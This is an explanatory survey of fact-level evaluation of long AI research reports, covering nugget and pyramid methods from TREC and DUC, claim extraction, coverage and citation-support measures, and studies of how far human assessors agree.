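# Checking long AI research reports by breaking them into individual facts

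## What it means to check a report fact by fact

In fact-by-fact checking, an evaluator breaks a long text into small statements and answers a yes-or-no question about each one, instead of giving the whole text a single grade. Researchers in question answering and automatic summarisation developed the method in the early 2000s, working by hand, and since 2023 others have applied it to the output of large language models. More recent work applies it to the reports of deep research agents. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines these agents as systems of one or more language models with web search tools that gather and analyse online information on their own and write it up at length, with citations.

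These reports take minutes to produce and much longer to check. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) put 100 queries to four commercial systems. OpenAI's reports averaged about 6,900 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 5,000 English words, and 109 pairings of a claim with a cited source. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) estimate that reading 5,000 words ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes. Opening the citation in each pairing and spending three minutes on it would add about five and a half hours.

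In interviews for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026), peer reviewers said they checked citations selectively, partly for lack of time and partly for lack of knowledge. One expected to struggle with a paper from a completely different area. People who commission a report from an agent often have the same problem, because they are asking about a subject they don't know well.

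Scalable oversight is AI safety researchers' term for the general problem of supervising AI work that the supervisor could not fully check unaided. The emphasis has shifted from using limited human attention well, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), to supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs, in work by Bowman and colleagues. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compare the two definitions and argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before its content passes expert understanding. They are writing about code and experiments, but the argument also applies to a market survey, which can have too many sentences to check even if none of them is difficult.

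Fact-by-fact checking replaces one large judgment about a report with many small ones. Judging whether a whole report is reliable can take an expert a week, but almost anyone who can read a source can tell whether a particular paragraph of it gives the figure in a particular sentence. The overseer can hand these small checks to an assistant or a judge model (a language model that grades in place of a human assessor), or check only a random sample of sentences. Small units also help because a single sentence often contains both supported and unsupported facts. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and found that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones, so that calling the whole sentence either true or false would be wrong. It is disputed whether many sound small judgments add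 up to a sound judgment of the whole report.

### Coverage, factual precision and citation support

A report can leave out something its reader needed, state something false, or cite a source that does not back the sentence. Each of these failures has its own measure. Coverage, also called nugget recall, is the share of the expected facts that the report contains. Factual precision is the share of the report's claims that are true or supported by evidence. Citation support concerns only whether the cited source backs the sentence that cites it.

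An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Someone asks whether veloprine, an imaginary blood-pressure drug, works and is safe, and gets this passage:

> The main trial of veloprine enrolled 412 adults. Over twelve weeks the drug lowered systolic blood pressure by nine points more than a placebo. The national regulator approved it in March 2025.

The opening sentence cites the trial registry, which gives the same number. The sentence on blood pressure cites the journal article, which printed nine points, but the journal later corrected the figure to six. The drug was approved, but the source cited for the approval is a company press release from January 2025 that announces only the application. A specialist has listed four facts that a good answer should contain: the size of the trial, the drug's advantage over a placebo, the approval, and the eleven participants who developed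 liver injuries.

| Fact | In the passage? | True? | Does the cited source back it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial enrolled 412 adults | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drug beat the placebo (by nine points, in the passage) | Yes | No, by six | Yes |
| Approval in March 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Eleven liver injuries | No | | |

If each sentence counts as one claim, factual precision and citation support are both 2/3, though a different sentence fails each check. Coverage is 3/4. The blood-pressure sentence counts toward coverage despite its wrong number, because the matching item on the specialist's list is only whether the drug beat the placebo. No sentence mentions the fact that would matter most to a patient, and this omission lowers coverage but not factual precision or citation support.

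Different measures also give different scores on real reports. Chen and colleagues measure coverage as a weighted average over a list of criteria for each question, scoring each criterion 1, 0.5 or 0 for complete, partial or absent content. A language model extracts the report's claims, and a judge model compares each claim with the pages it cites. Citation faithfulness is the share of cited claims that those pages support, and claim groundedness is the share of all claims, cited or not, that they support. On a question set called ResearchRubrics, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research scored 62.3% on coverage, 63.6% on faithfulness and 28.8% on groundedness. Faithfulness and groundedness have the same numerator, so their ratio suggests that only about 45% of the claims had a citation. A true claim without a citation lowers groundedness as much as a false one does, so the groundedness score does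 not mean that 71% of the claims were false.

Whether a claim is true and whether its citation supports it are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse because a checker usually judges truth by looking at sources. *Wyvern* (Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues, 2026) describes a research field split between groups that test whether the cited text implies the claim and groups that compare the claim with correct answers from elsewhere. *CompareDR* (2026) prompts its judge model to give both verdicts on every claim. The model must judge the citation only by the source the report cited, even if other sources support the claim, but it may use all the evidence to judge whether the claim is true.

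Because sources conflict and users trust different ones, Min and colleagues count a statement as correct if a chosen knowledge source supports it. They use Wikipedia. A more basic check, which evaluators can overlook, is whether the cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of web addresses were fabricated and points out that measures of citation support assume the addresses work. A working link does not show that a claim is accurate, however. Across the 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), links generally opened and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was still the weakest of the three qualities measured.

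### Nuggets, content units and atomic claims

The literature has three common names for these small statements, each from a different line of work. The first, nugget, comes from question answering. *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) defined a nugget as a fact for which an assessor, the person marking the answers, can decide yes or no whether a response contains it. The nuggets for one question form its answer key. Vital nuggets must appear in a good answer; later work calls the rest okay, meaning worthwhile but not required. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example key for the query "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", in which "African rulers exchanged slaves for firearms" is vital and the growth of slavery inside Africa is okay. A nugget is matched by meaning, so an answer can contain it without using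 any of the same words.

In the evaluation of summaries, a summary content unit (SCU) is a piece of meaning, no bigger than a clause, that one or more human summaries of the same material express. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) gives the example of six summaries of an industrial espionage case. All six say in some form that a manager named Lopez left General Motors for Volkswagen, so this unit has a weight of six. The date of the move, March 1993, appears in only three, so it has a weight of three. The weighted units form a pyramid whose top level contains the few facts found in every summary.

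Atomic claims are extracted from the text being checked. Min and colleagues call them "atomic facts" and define one as a short sentence conveying one piece of information, but "claim" is the safer word because the statement may be false. The definition doesn't settle how finely to split a sentence. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which a checker could keep whole or split into separate facts about the medal, the venue and the date. In a comparison of splitting methods by Wanner and colleagues (2024), which *Molecular Facts* cites, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9. A factual precision of 90% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator split the text. Extraction usually also requires decontextualisation, which means rewriting each claim so that a checker can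 understand it on its own, for example by replacing "she" with the person's name.

### Breaking up the reference or breaking up the report

In reference-side decomposition, a checker breaks an answer key or model answer into nuggets or SCUs, which describe what the report should contain, and looks for each one in the report. In report-side decomposition, the checker breaks the report itself into atomic claims and looks for each one in the evidence. Only reference-side decomposition can reveal an omission, because a list of the report's claims doesn't include what the report left out.

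*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether judge models do better when they break up the answer they are checking or the reference answer they compare it with. The judges had to label incomplete answers as only partially supported. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each need several answers, the incomplete answers kept only the first half of the required list. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of them when it broke up the answer and 87% when it broke up the reference. The stronger Opus-4.6 recognised 55.5% and 95%, respectively. On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers are popular misconceptions that contradict the reference, the two methods did about equally well.

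The study's design partly explains the size of the ASQA gap. Zhang's incomplete answers contain nothing false, the main report-side prompt doesn't mention completeness, and, as Zhang acknowledges, the reference-side judge performs almost the same test that generated the labels. Still, even careful checking of every sentence in the veloprine passage will not reveal the liver injuries.

### The measures

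Precision is the share of a system's output that is correct, and recall is the share of the expected output that it produced. If a report makes 50 claims and 40 are correct, its precision is 0.80. If it contains 12 of 20 expected nuggets, its recall is 0.60. It is easy to score well on either measure alone. Voorhees noted that a system could get perfect recall on every question by returning the entire document collection, and Min and colleagues concede that a model can raise its precision by writing fewer facts.

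Evaluators usually combine precision (P) and recall (R) into the F-measure, their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). With precision 0.80 and recall 0.60, the F-measure is 0.69. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a report with precision 1.0 and recall 0.1 scores 0.18, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary average. A weighted version, (β² + 1)PR/(β²P + R), favours recall when β is greater than 1. Voorhees used β = 5, which lowers the score in the first example to 0.61, close to the recall of 0.60.

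A variant called F1@K needs no answer key. It calculates recall as the number of supported claims divided by a target number K, capped at 1. *FactReasoner* (2025) gives an example with K = 7, precision 0.43 and F1@K 0.57, which is consistent with six supported claims out of fourteen. A report can get full recall by making enough supported claims, even if they aren't the ones the reader needed.

Two further measures describe agreement between judges. Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If people rank four systems A, B, C, D and a judge model ranks them A, B, D, C, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

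Chance-corrected agreement is used for yes-or-no marks. The common form, Cohen's kappa, is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). Suppose two assessors each mark 90 of 100 nuggets as present and agree on 86. If they marked at random at those rates, they would agree on about 82, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.22. The correction is needed because 86% agreement sounds far better than that.

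### Ranking systems and trusting one report

Most of the evidence for fact-level scoring concerns how well it identifies which systems are better on average, which matters to developers, rather than how well it judges a single report. Pradeep and colleagues give figures for both from one experiment. They had language models write nuggets and mark answers for the 2024 round of TREC, a US government-run series of evaluations of search technology, and compared the results with scores from human assessors on 56 questions. When they ranked systems by their average scores over many questions, tau between the automatic and human rankings was between 0.73 and 0.90. When they ranked the systems on each question separately and averaged the taus, it fell to between 0.36 and 0.54. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.90 means that the two methods order 95% of pairs of systems the same way, and a tau of 0.36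 means 68%, where chance would give 50%. Pradeep and colleagues call the framework inadequate for fine-grained debugging of individual answers.

Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose an automatic score typically misses the human score on one answer by 0.2, in a random direction. Over 56 questions, the typical error of the mean shrinks to 0.2/√56, or about 0.03, which is small enough to distinguish two systems whose mean scores differ by 0.1. On a single question, the typical error is still 0.2, twice that difference. Pradeep and colleagues also found that their judge model was stricter than the human assessors. If it is equally strict with every system, the ranking does not change, but a reader who accepts only reports above a fixed score will reject good ones.

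Even an exact score is not enough for a reader deciding whether to trust a particular report. In the data of Fan and colleagues, a judge model found that the cited source fully supported the claim in 71% of OpenAI's pairings. At that rate, a report with 109 pairings would have about 32 that the judge did not find fully supported, and the reader couldn't tell from the percentage which ones they are or whether the conclusion depends on any of them. The reader needs three things that even a high run-level tau doesn't provide: a claim-by-claim record with the evidence attached, some indication of which claims matter most, and an estimate of how often the checker passes a wrong claim.

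## Writing the list of expected facts by hand

To measure a report's coverage, someone first has to decide which facts a good report should contain. In the early 2000s, evaluators developed two ways to do this by hand. For the question-answering evaluations at TREC, one assessor listed the expected facts and decided which were essential. Researchers who evaluated automatic summaries asked several people to summarise the same articles, then counted how many of their summaries included each fact. The TREC method is still in use, and *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) adopts it to score answers that language models write from retrieved documents.

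### The 2003 definitions pilot

Voorhees tested the method in a pilot at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs TREC. Earlier TREC questions had short factual answers that an assessor could mark right or wrong. The pilot used 25 questions such as "What is mold?" and "Who is Colin Powell?". Answers to these can be partly right, so the assessors needed a way to give partial credit. Six research groups submitted a total of eight runs, where a run is one system's answers to all the questions. Each answer was a list of text fragments, with no limit on their number or length.

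Two assessors judged every response independently. One had written the question and the other had not. They began by giving each response marks from 0 to 10 for content and for organisation. Then they judged the same responses again by nuggets:

1. The assessor read all the systems' responses to the question, along with a short definition that the question's author had written beforehand.
2. From this material the assessor wrote a list of nuggets.
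3. The assessor decided which nuggets were vital.
4. The assessor went through each response and marked where each nugget appeared, counting a repeated nugget only once.

NIST kept this procedure when it moved from the pilot to full-scale evaluations. Voorhees reports in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that NIST gave the assessor a single list of all the systems' answers. The assessor could also draw on searches made while developing the question. A nugget had to be interesting, in the assessor's opinion.

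Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, reprint the answer key for AARP, an American organisation for older people. The four vital nuggets are that AARP has more than 30 million members, is the largest organisation for seniors, is the largest dues-paying organisation, and lets people join from the age of 50. The five okay nuggets include the fact that volunteers do most of the work. Two of the five are almost identical, with AARP receiving millions "for" product endorsements in one and "from" them in the other. Hand-made keys can be untidy, and a single sentence in a response could match both of these entries.

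### Recall, length and the F score

The pilot and the later TREC evaluations counted only vital nuggets toward recall. A response with all five of AARP's okay nuggets but no vital ones would have zero recall, and so a final score of zero.

Precision was harder to calculate, because an assessor would have to know how many facts the response contained in total, including those not in the key. Voorhees reported that assessors in a trial before the pilot found listing them all "so difficult as to be unworkable". Her example is a fragment from an answer about the actor Christopher Reeve: "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". This could count as one fact or as four (Reeve stars in the film, the film is a remake, ABC made it, and it is on this Sunday).

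Scoring recall alone would have favored long responses, so Voorhees also used length as a substitute for precision, a method borrowed from the evaluation of summaries. A response gets an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each vital or okay nugget it contains. Its precision is 1 if it stays within the allowance and allowance/length if it is longer, so a response twice as long as its allowance has a precision of 0.5.

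This measures concision, not factual precision. A false sentence lowers a system's score exactly as much as a true sentence of the same length that matches nothing in the key. The assessors' marks out of ten had at least taken misleading content into account.

The final score is a weighted F-measure of recall and precision, with β set to 5 in the pilot and in TREC 2003 and to 3 in the next two years. Voorhees called the value of 5 arbitrary, but she chose a high value because the assessors had cared more about content than organisation in their first round of marking, and because length only roughly approximates precision.

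The answer about Reeve shows how the calculation works. The assessor's key had six nuggets. The vital ones were his acting, his accident, and his treatment or therapy. The okay ones were his activism on spinal cord injury, his autobiography, and his activism on human embryo research. The response's five fragments contained two vital nuggets, the acting and the accident, and one okay nugget, from a fragment that called him "a spokesman for the cause".

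- Recall is 2/3, because the response contains two of the three vital nuggets.
- The allowance is 300 characters, for three nuggets. The response has about 170, so precision is 1.
- With β = 5, F is (26 × 1 × 2/3)/(25 × 1 + 2/3), or about 0.675.

Two of the five fragments, "the name attraction" and the one about "Rear Window", matched nothing in the key. They didn't lower the system's score, because the response was still well within its allowance. Much heavier padding would have lowered it only slightly. The table gives the score for the same three nuggets in longer responses, with β = 1 (recall and precision weighted equally) for comparison.

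| Length in characters | Precision | F with β = 5 | F with β = 3 | F with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 600 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The allowance suited definitions of a few hundred characters, but it is too small for long reports. A 5,000-word report has about 25,000 characters, at five letters a word. If the key has 20 nuggets and the report contains all of them, the allowance is 2,000 characters and the precision is 0.08. With β = 3, the report would score only 0.47.

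### How the assessors' rankings compared

The pilot tested whether two people who each wrote their own key would reach similar conclusions about the systems. With marks out of ten, the question authors ranked the eight runs F, A, D, E, B, G, C, H, and the other assessors ranked them F, A, E, G, D, B, H, C, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.71. With nuggets, the question authors ranked them F, A, D, G, E, B, C, H, and the other assessors ranked them F, A, G, D, E, B, C, H, which gives a tau of 0.93. The two nugget rankings differ only in the order of D and G, to which both groups gave almost equal scores.

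The two groups agreed on the order of the runs, but the second assessors gave every run a higher average score than the question authors did, by between 0.035 and 0.109. System E averaged 0.555 with the question authors and 0.657 with the second assessors, so under a rule such as "accept anything above 0.6" it would have failed with the first group and passed with the second.

The eight runs were also fairly easy to tell apart. System H always returned a single snippet, and its responses averaged 34 characters, while system B's averaged 1,237. Changing β made more difference than changing the assessor. As Voorhees lowered β, giving concision more weight, the terse system G rose from fourth place to first on the question authors' judgments, and B fell from sixth to last.

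Full-scale evaluations involved many more systems, and many of them had similar scores. Voorhees reports that with the 50 definition questions of TREC 2003, two runs' scores had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real, and few pairs did. In 2004, 28 groups submitted 63 runs, and the best average on the nugget-scored questions was 0.460. On 41 of the 64 questions, at least half the runs scored zero. Recall depends only on vital nuggets, and Lin and Demner-Fushman point out that some questions had very few of them. In 2004, 15 questions had two vital nuggets and another two questions had only one.

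The 2004 evaluation also included an accidental test of how consistently one person marks. Some groups submitted several runs with the same answers to the nugget-scored questions, which gave 13 pairs to compare. NIST had one assessor judge all the responses to a question, so any difference within a pair came from the same person marking the same text differently. In nine pairs, at least one question got two different scores, and in the worst pair 12 of the 64 did. The paired runs' average scores over all 64 questions never differed by more than 0.012.

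### DUC and the single model summary

The Document Understanding Conference (DUC), also run by NIST, evaluated automatic summaries. In 2003 its main test material was 30 sets of about ten news articles. Each set ran to roughly 5,000 words, and the task was to summarise it in 100. The list of expected facts came from a summary that a person had written.

Nenkova and Passonneau describe the procedure in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*. A person read all the articles in a set and wrote a 100-word model summary. Software split the model summary into units of about a clause each and split the summary being tested into sentences. For each unit, a judge marked every sentence that expressed at least some of its content, then estimated how much of the unit's meaning those sentences expressed together, choosing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. The tested summary's score was the average over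 all the units.

One fault was that each summary was scored against a single model summary. NIST had collected four human summaries for each set of articles, and there was no criterion for choosing which one served as the model. People who summarise the same articles include different facts, so a good summary could score badly because it included different facts from the model. *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (Passonneau and Nenkova, 2003), a technical report on the same work, examined the DUC scores of 90 human summaries. The scores averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.82, while some machine summaries reached 0.5. Nenkova and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of DUC data in which the choice of model affected a summary's score more than the choice of summariser did.

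Judges also had trouble with the percentages. Nenkova and Passonneau say that judges agreed with their own earlier judgment in only 82% of cases, citing Lin and Hovy's *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*. Lin and Hovy had noticed that many systems in DUC 2001 copied sentences straight from the articles, so the same sentence turned up in several summaries and the judge compared it with the same unit of the model summary more than once. The judges chose among "all", "most", "some", "hardly any" and "none". In the single-document task, 18% of 5,921 judgments were inconsistent.

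For summaries of several documents, which are more like research reports, only 7.6% of 6,963 judgments were inconsistent. That may overstate the judges' consistency, since systems summarizing ten articles are less likely to copy the same sentence, and a judge who sees a sentence only once can't contradict an earlier mark. Even so, the 82% figure applies only to the single-document task. The inconsistencies affected the results in both tasks. Depending on which of the conflicting marks were used, the 16 entrants in the multi-document task could be ranked in 162 different orders, although they stayed within the same broad performance groups.

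In an example from Lin and Hovy, the model summary of an earthquake story says that "3,000 and perhaps … 5,000 people have been killed", and a system's summary says "Thousands of people are feared dead". It is hard to tell whether the system's summary expresses all, most or some of the meaning. A nugget assessor also has to make a judgment, but only about whether the fact is present or absent.

### The pyramid method

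In 2004 Nenkova and Passonneau proposed using the differences among human summaries to estimate how important each fact is. If four people summarise the same articles, a fact that all four include is probably more important than a fact that only one includes. The evaluator can therefore weight each fact by the number of writers who included it, without asking anyone to rate its importance.

Their example comes from a DUC set on the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. An annotator first finds similar sentences in the four summaries. One writer wrote "Two Libyan suspects were indicted in 1991". Another gave the same date and added that the plane was a Pan Am jumbo jet. A third wrote that the United States and Britain had accused two Libyans of the bombing, but gave no date. The annotator then looks for what these sentences share. All four summaries say that two Libyans were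 officially accused of the bombing, so this becomes an SCU with a weight of 4. Three of them date the indictment to 1991, so this becomes a separate SCU with a weight of 3. The annotator divides the rest of the four sentences into nine other units.

The comparison also determines how finely the annotator splits the text. In a set about a financial crisis at Philippine Airlines, all four summaries included the airline's debt of over $2 billion. The annotators at first treated the debt and the airline's inability to pay it as one unit, but split them when they noticed that only three of the writers had said the airline could not make its payments. If all four had said so, there would have been no reason to split the unit. TREC assessors had no such rule and decided for themselves how much to put in one nugget.

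Units with the same weight form one tier of the pyramid. The four Philippine Airlines summaries produced 35 units: two of weight 4, six of weight 3, twelve of weight 2 and fifteen of weight 1.

### The pyramid score

A summary's pyramid score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total that any summary with the same number of units could reach. Suppose the pyramid has n tiers, |Tᵢ| is the number of units in the tier with weight i, and Dᵢ is the number of those units that the summary contains. The summary has X units altogether, and any unit that is not in the pyramid has a weight of 0. Then:

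- D = Σ i × Dᵢ, summed over all the tiers.
- Max = Σ i × |Tᵢ| over the tiers above tier j, plus j × (X − the number of units in those tiers).
- The score is P = D/Max.

Tier j is the one where the count of X units runs out when one takes units from the top down.

For example, a pyramid might have 2 units of weight 4, 3 of weight 3, 5 of weight 2 and 10 of weight 1. A summary with six units, weighted 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0, has a total weight D of 13. The best possible six-unit summary would contain both units of weight 4, all three of weight 3 and one of weight 2, so Max is 8 + 9 + 2, or 19. The score is 13/19, or 0.68. Any of the five units of weight 2 could fill the last place, so there are five ideal summaries of this length, all scoring 1, whereas a single model summary allows for only one ideal.

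A summary can score well by choosing its facts well, even if it contains few of them. A summary whose only unit had weight 4 would score 4/4, or 1. Nenkova and colleagues compare the original score to precision for this reason, and in 2007 they described a modified version that works like recall and is closer to coverage. It replaces X in the calculation of Max with the average number of units in the human summaries. In the example, the four human summaries contain 37 units in total, or about nine each, counting a unit once for each summary it appears in. An ideal summary of nine units has a total weight of 8 + 9 + 8, or 25. The six-unit summary now scores 13/25, or 0.52, and the summary with a single top unit scores 4/25, or 0.16.

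It also avoids the problem that led Voorhees to abandon true precision. For the original score, an annotator has to count every unit in the summary, including those that match nothing in the pyramid. In DUC 2005, where the summaries were 250 words long, many annotators said they were unsure how to divide this unmatched content. The modified score does not require this count. It was less sensitive to annotation errors, distinguished better between systems and agreed more closely with the other human ratings.

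### Reliability, and how many summaries it takes

Nenkova and Passonneau tested whether two people would build the same pyramid from the same summaries by comparing two annotations of the Philippine Airlines set. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and, like kappa, equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Alpha was 0.81, and by a common convention values above 0.67 indicate good reliability. However, Nenkova and Passonneau were themselves the two annotators, and they tested only one set of four summaries.

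People with less practice used the method at DUC 2005. A team at Columbia University built 20 pyramids, and 26 conference participants and volunteers marked the systems' summaries against them. In six of the sets, two people marked each summary. Nenkova and colleagues report that alpha on these sets was between 0.49 and 0.68, below 0.81 even though the annotators were only matching summaries to a finished list. The two annotators agreed more closely on the resulting scores than on individual marks, with scores for the same summary differing by about 0.06 on average.

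Two NIST assessors rated from 1 to 5 how well each summary responded to the request. Across 25 systems, average modified pyramid scores correlated with the two assessors' ratings at 0.81 and 0.90, while the assessors' ratings correlated with each other at 0.83. For ranking systems, the pyramid scores therefore agreed with each assessor about as well as the assessors agreed with each other.

A pyramid built from too few summaries has the same weakness as a single model. In the Philippine Airlines set, a summary by a writer known as J scored 0.10 against the one model that DUC used, the lowest of the three summaries that DUC scored. Against a pyramid of the three other original summaries, J scored 0.43 and was still last of the four writers. Nenkova and Passonneau then collected six more summaries of the same articles. Against a pyramid of nine, J scored 0.63 and came first. Many of the new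 writers had reported the airline's failed talks with Cathay Pacific, as J had. Writer A had left out the talks, and A's score fell from 0.76 to 0.52.

To find out how many summaries are enough, Nenkova and Passonneau used ten summaries for each of three sets of articles. They compared each pair of summaries using a nine-summary pyramid, treating scores within 0.06 of each other as equal, and took the results as correct. They then counted how often smaller pyramids gave a different result.

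| Summaries in the pyramid | Wrong verdicts, all pairs | Better summary scored lower, unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 8% |
| 2 | 26% | 3% |
| 3 | 18% | 1% |
| 4 | 14% | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 0% |
| 6 | 6% | 0% |

They concluded that a pyramid needs at least five summaries, although elsewhere in the paper they say four or five best balance effort and reliability. With five, most of the remaining errors are failures to detect a real difference.

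Teufel and van Halteren, who did similar work on summaries of single texts, found that 20 to 30 summaries were needed. Nenkova and colleagues attribute the gap to the standard each group set. Teufel and van Halteren wanted the whole ranking to stay almost unchanged whichever summaries they used, however small the differences between scores. Suppose six systems score from 0.69 down to 0.64 on one pyramid and in the reverse order on another. On Teufel and van Halteren's test the two pyramids disagree completely, while on Nenkova and colleagues' test all six systems are tied both times. Five summaries are therefore enough to separate clearly different 100-word summaries when all the writers have read the same ten articles. This doesn't show whether five would be enough for an open research question, where each writer would also choose what to read.

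### One person's judgment or a count of several

The TREC method needs one assessor per question, who stands in for the user asking it, so a single opinion can decide the score. The assessor for the Christopher Reeve question labelled his treatment "vital" and his activism on spinal cord injury only "okay". If the assessor had swapped those two labels, the same response would have contained all three vital nuggets and scored 1 instead of 0.675. In 2005, the only vital nugget for the F-16 fighter aircraft was that the first ones were built in 1974, so an otherwise excellent answer without that fact scored zero. As a compromise, Lin and Demner-Fushman proposed that one assessor list the nuggets and several people vote on which are vital.

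The pyramid method replaces that opinion with a record of what people included when they were limited to 100 words. This gives finer distinctions than vital and okay, but it assumes, as Nenkova and colleagues state, that the writers are equally capable. It also takes a lot of work, because five people have to read the material and each write a summary before the annotator can start comparing them. For the kind of question people give to a research agent, all five would have to do the research themselves.

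Nenkova and colleagues reject judging a nugget's importance by counting how many of the systems' answers contain it, though this would take less work. Nuggets come mostly from the output of automatic systems, and many systems returning something is not evidence that a person would think it important.

Neither list is ever complete. A TREC key contains only facts that the systems returned or the assessor found while searching, so a fact they all missed cannot lower anyone's score. A user with one report from one agent has no other answers to draw on. A pyramid keeps growing as more writers contribute. In Nenkova and Passonneau's data, 100-word summaries by four writers yielded 34 to 40 distinct units, and summaries by ten writers yielded about 60.

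The two methods also treat a fact that few people know about differently. Suppose five people summarise the evidence in the veloprine example. All five give the size of the trial, but only one mentions the eleven liver injuries. The pyramid gives the size of the trial a weight of 5 and the injuries a weight of 1. A single assessor who understood the drug could mark the injuries as vital, but one who did not might leave them off the list.

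## How far human assessors agree

Assessors who check a text fact by fact can disagree about which facts matter, whether the text contains a given fact, whether a cited source supports a sentence, and whether a claim is true. In the 2003 pilot, each assessor wrote a separate key and then marked the answers against it, so the results combined disagreement about which facts matter with disagreement about whether an answer contained them. Later studies measured the two kinds of disagreement separately.

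### Which nuggets matter

Lin and Demner-Fushman kept NIST's lists of nuggets and its record of which answers contained them, changing only the vital and okay labels. They recruited nine new assessors, some graduate students at the University of Maryland and the rest volunteers from question-answering research. Each relabelled every nugget from TREC 2003, 2004 and 2005. The assessors saw the question and the list but no documents, and Lin and Demner-Fushman told them to make snap judgments.

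Every run was then rescored with each person's labels, and the resulting ranking was compared with the one from NIST's labels. Kendall's tau averaged 0.896 for 2003, 0.920 for 2004 and 0.884 for 2005. Even at the lowest of these averages, the two rankings put about 94% of pairs of runs in the same order. But the 72 runs of 2005 make 2,556 pairs, so a typical new assessor's labels reversed about 150 of them, even though the decisions about what the answers contained stayed the same.

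The labels had a larger effect on individual questions. Under NIST's labels, the median score was zero on 22 questions in 2003, 41 in 2004 and 44 in 2005, meaning that at least half the runs got no credit on those questions. The 2004 count was 29 of the 64 questions under one new assessor's labels and 49 under another's. When most runs score zero on a question, a developer learns almost nothing from it about which runs are better.

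Lin and Demner-Fushman's remedy, the nugget pyramid, combines everyone's labels. A nugget's weight is the number of assessors who called it vital, divided by the highest such number for any nugget in the same key, so the top nugget always has a weight of 1. Recall is then:

R = (total weight of the nuggets in the answer) / (total weight of the nuggets in the key)

The length allowance still determines precision. The official rule is the special case where vital nuggets have a weight of 1 and okay nuggets have a weight of 0.

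In the AARP key, the four nuggets that NIST's assessor had called vital got weights of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Of the five okay nuggets, the one about volunteers got 0.2, three got 0.1 each, and one got 0. The weights add up to 3.9. An answer with all five okay nuggets and no vital ones scored zero under the official rule, but with these weights its recall is 0.5/3.9, or 0.13.

| | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
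|---|---|---|---|
| Average tau, NIST's labels against each new assessor's | 0.896 | 0.920 | 0.884 |
| Average tau, ten-person pyramid against each person's labels | 0.936 | 0.941 | 0.927 |
| Questions with a median of zero, NIST's labels | 22 | 41 | 44 |
| Questions with a median of zero, large pyramid | 17 | 23 | 27 |

The pyramid's ranking was closer to the individual rankings than NIST's was. Part of that gain is automatic, because each assessor had supplied a tenth of the pyramid's labels. Most of the gain came from adding a second assessor. Lin and Demner-Fushman found a statistically significant rise from one assessor to two and no significant differences after that.

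Simple averaging would produce this pattern. Suppose each person's labels reflect a common opinion plus individual quirks. Averaging two people's labels halves the variance caused by quirks. Adding a third person removes only another sixth of the original variance, and the third through tenth people together remove 40%. The person whose ranking is used for comparison also has quirks, and adding other people to the pyramid cannot remove those.

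Extra assessors did more to reduce the number of questions with a median score of zero. That number reached its minimum with four assessors for 2003, seven for 2004 and nine for 2005. Lin and Demner-Fushman recommend about five. But the new assessors could only vote on nuggets already in the list, so a fact that NIST's assessor had missed stayed out of the key.

*Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Dang and Lin, 2007) analyses NIST's trial of the scheme in TREC 2006. Eight judges labelled the nuggets for 75 questions. The judge who had written the list labelled them twice, at different times, so each nugget got nine votes. In the key for Prince Edward's wedding, the location, St George's Chapel, got six votes for "vital", and the couple's long courtship got three. One of those three came from the list's author, who labelled the courtship "okay" the second time.

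Dang and Lin compared pyramid scores with scores from the author's labels alone, using Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line. The correlation was 0.987 for runs' average scores and 0.870 for scores on single questions. At 0.870, about a quarter of the variation in one set of scores is unrelated to the other. In 16.4% of cases, the pyramid gave credit to an answer that had scored zero under the author's labels. Under the pyramid, 617 of the 1,711 pairs of runs differed significantly, compared with 557 under the author's labels. The extra labelling took each judge a couple of hours.

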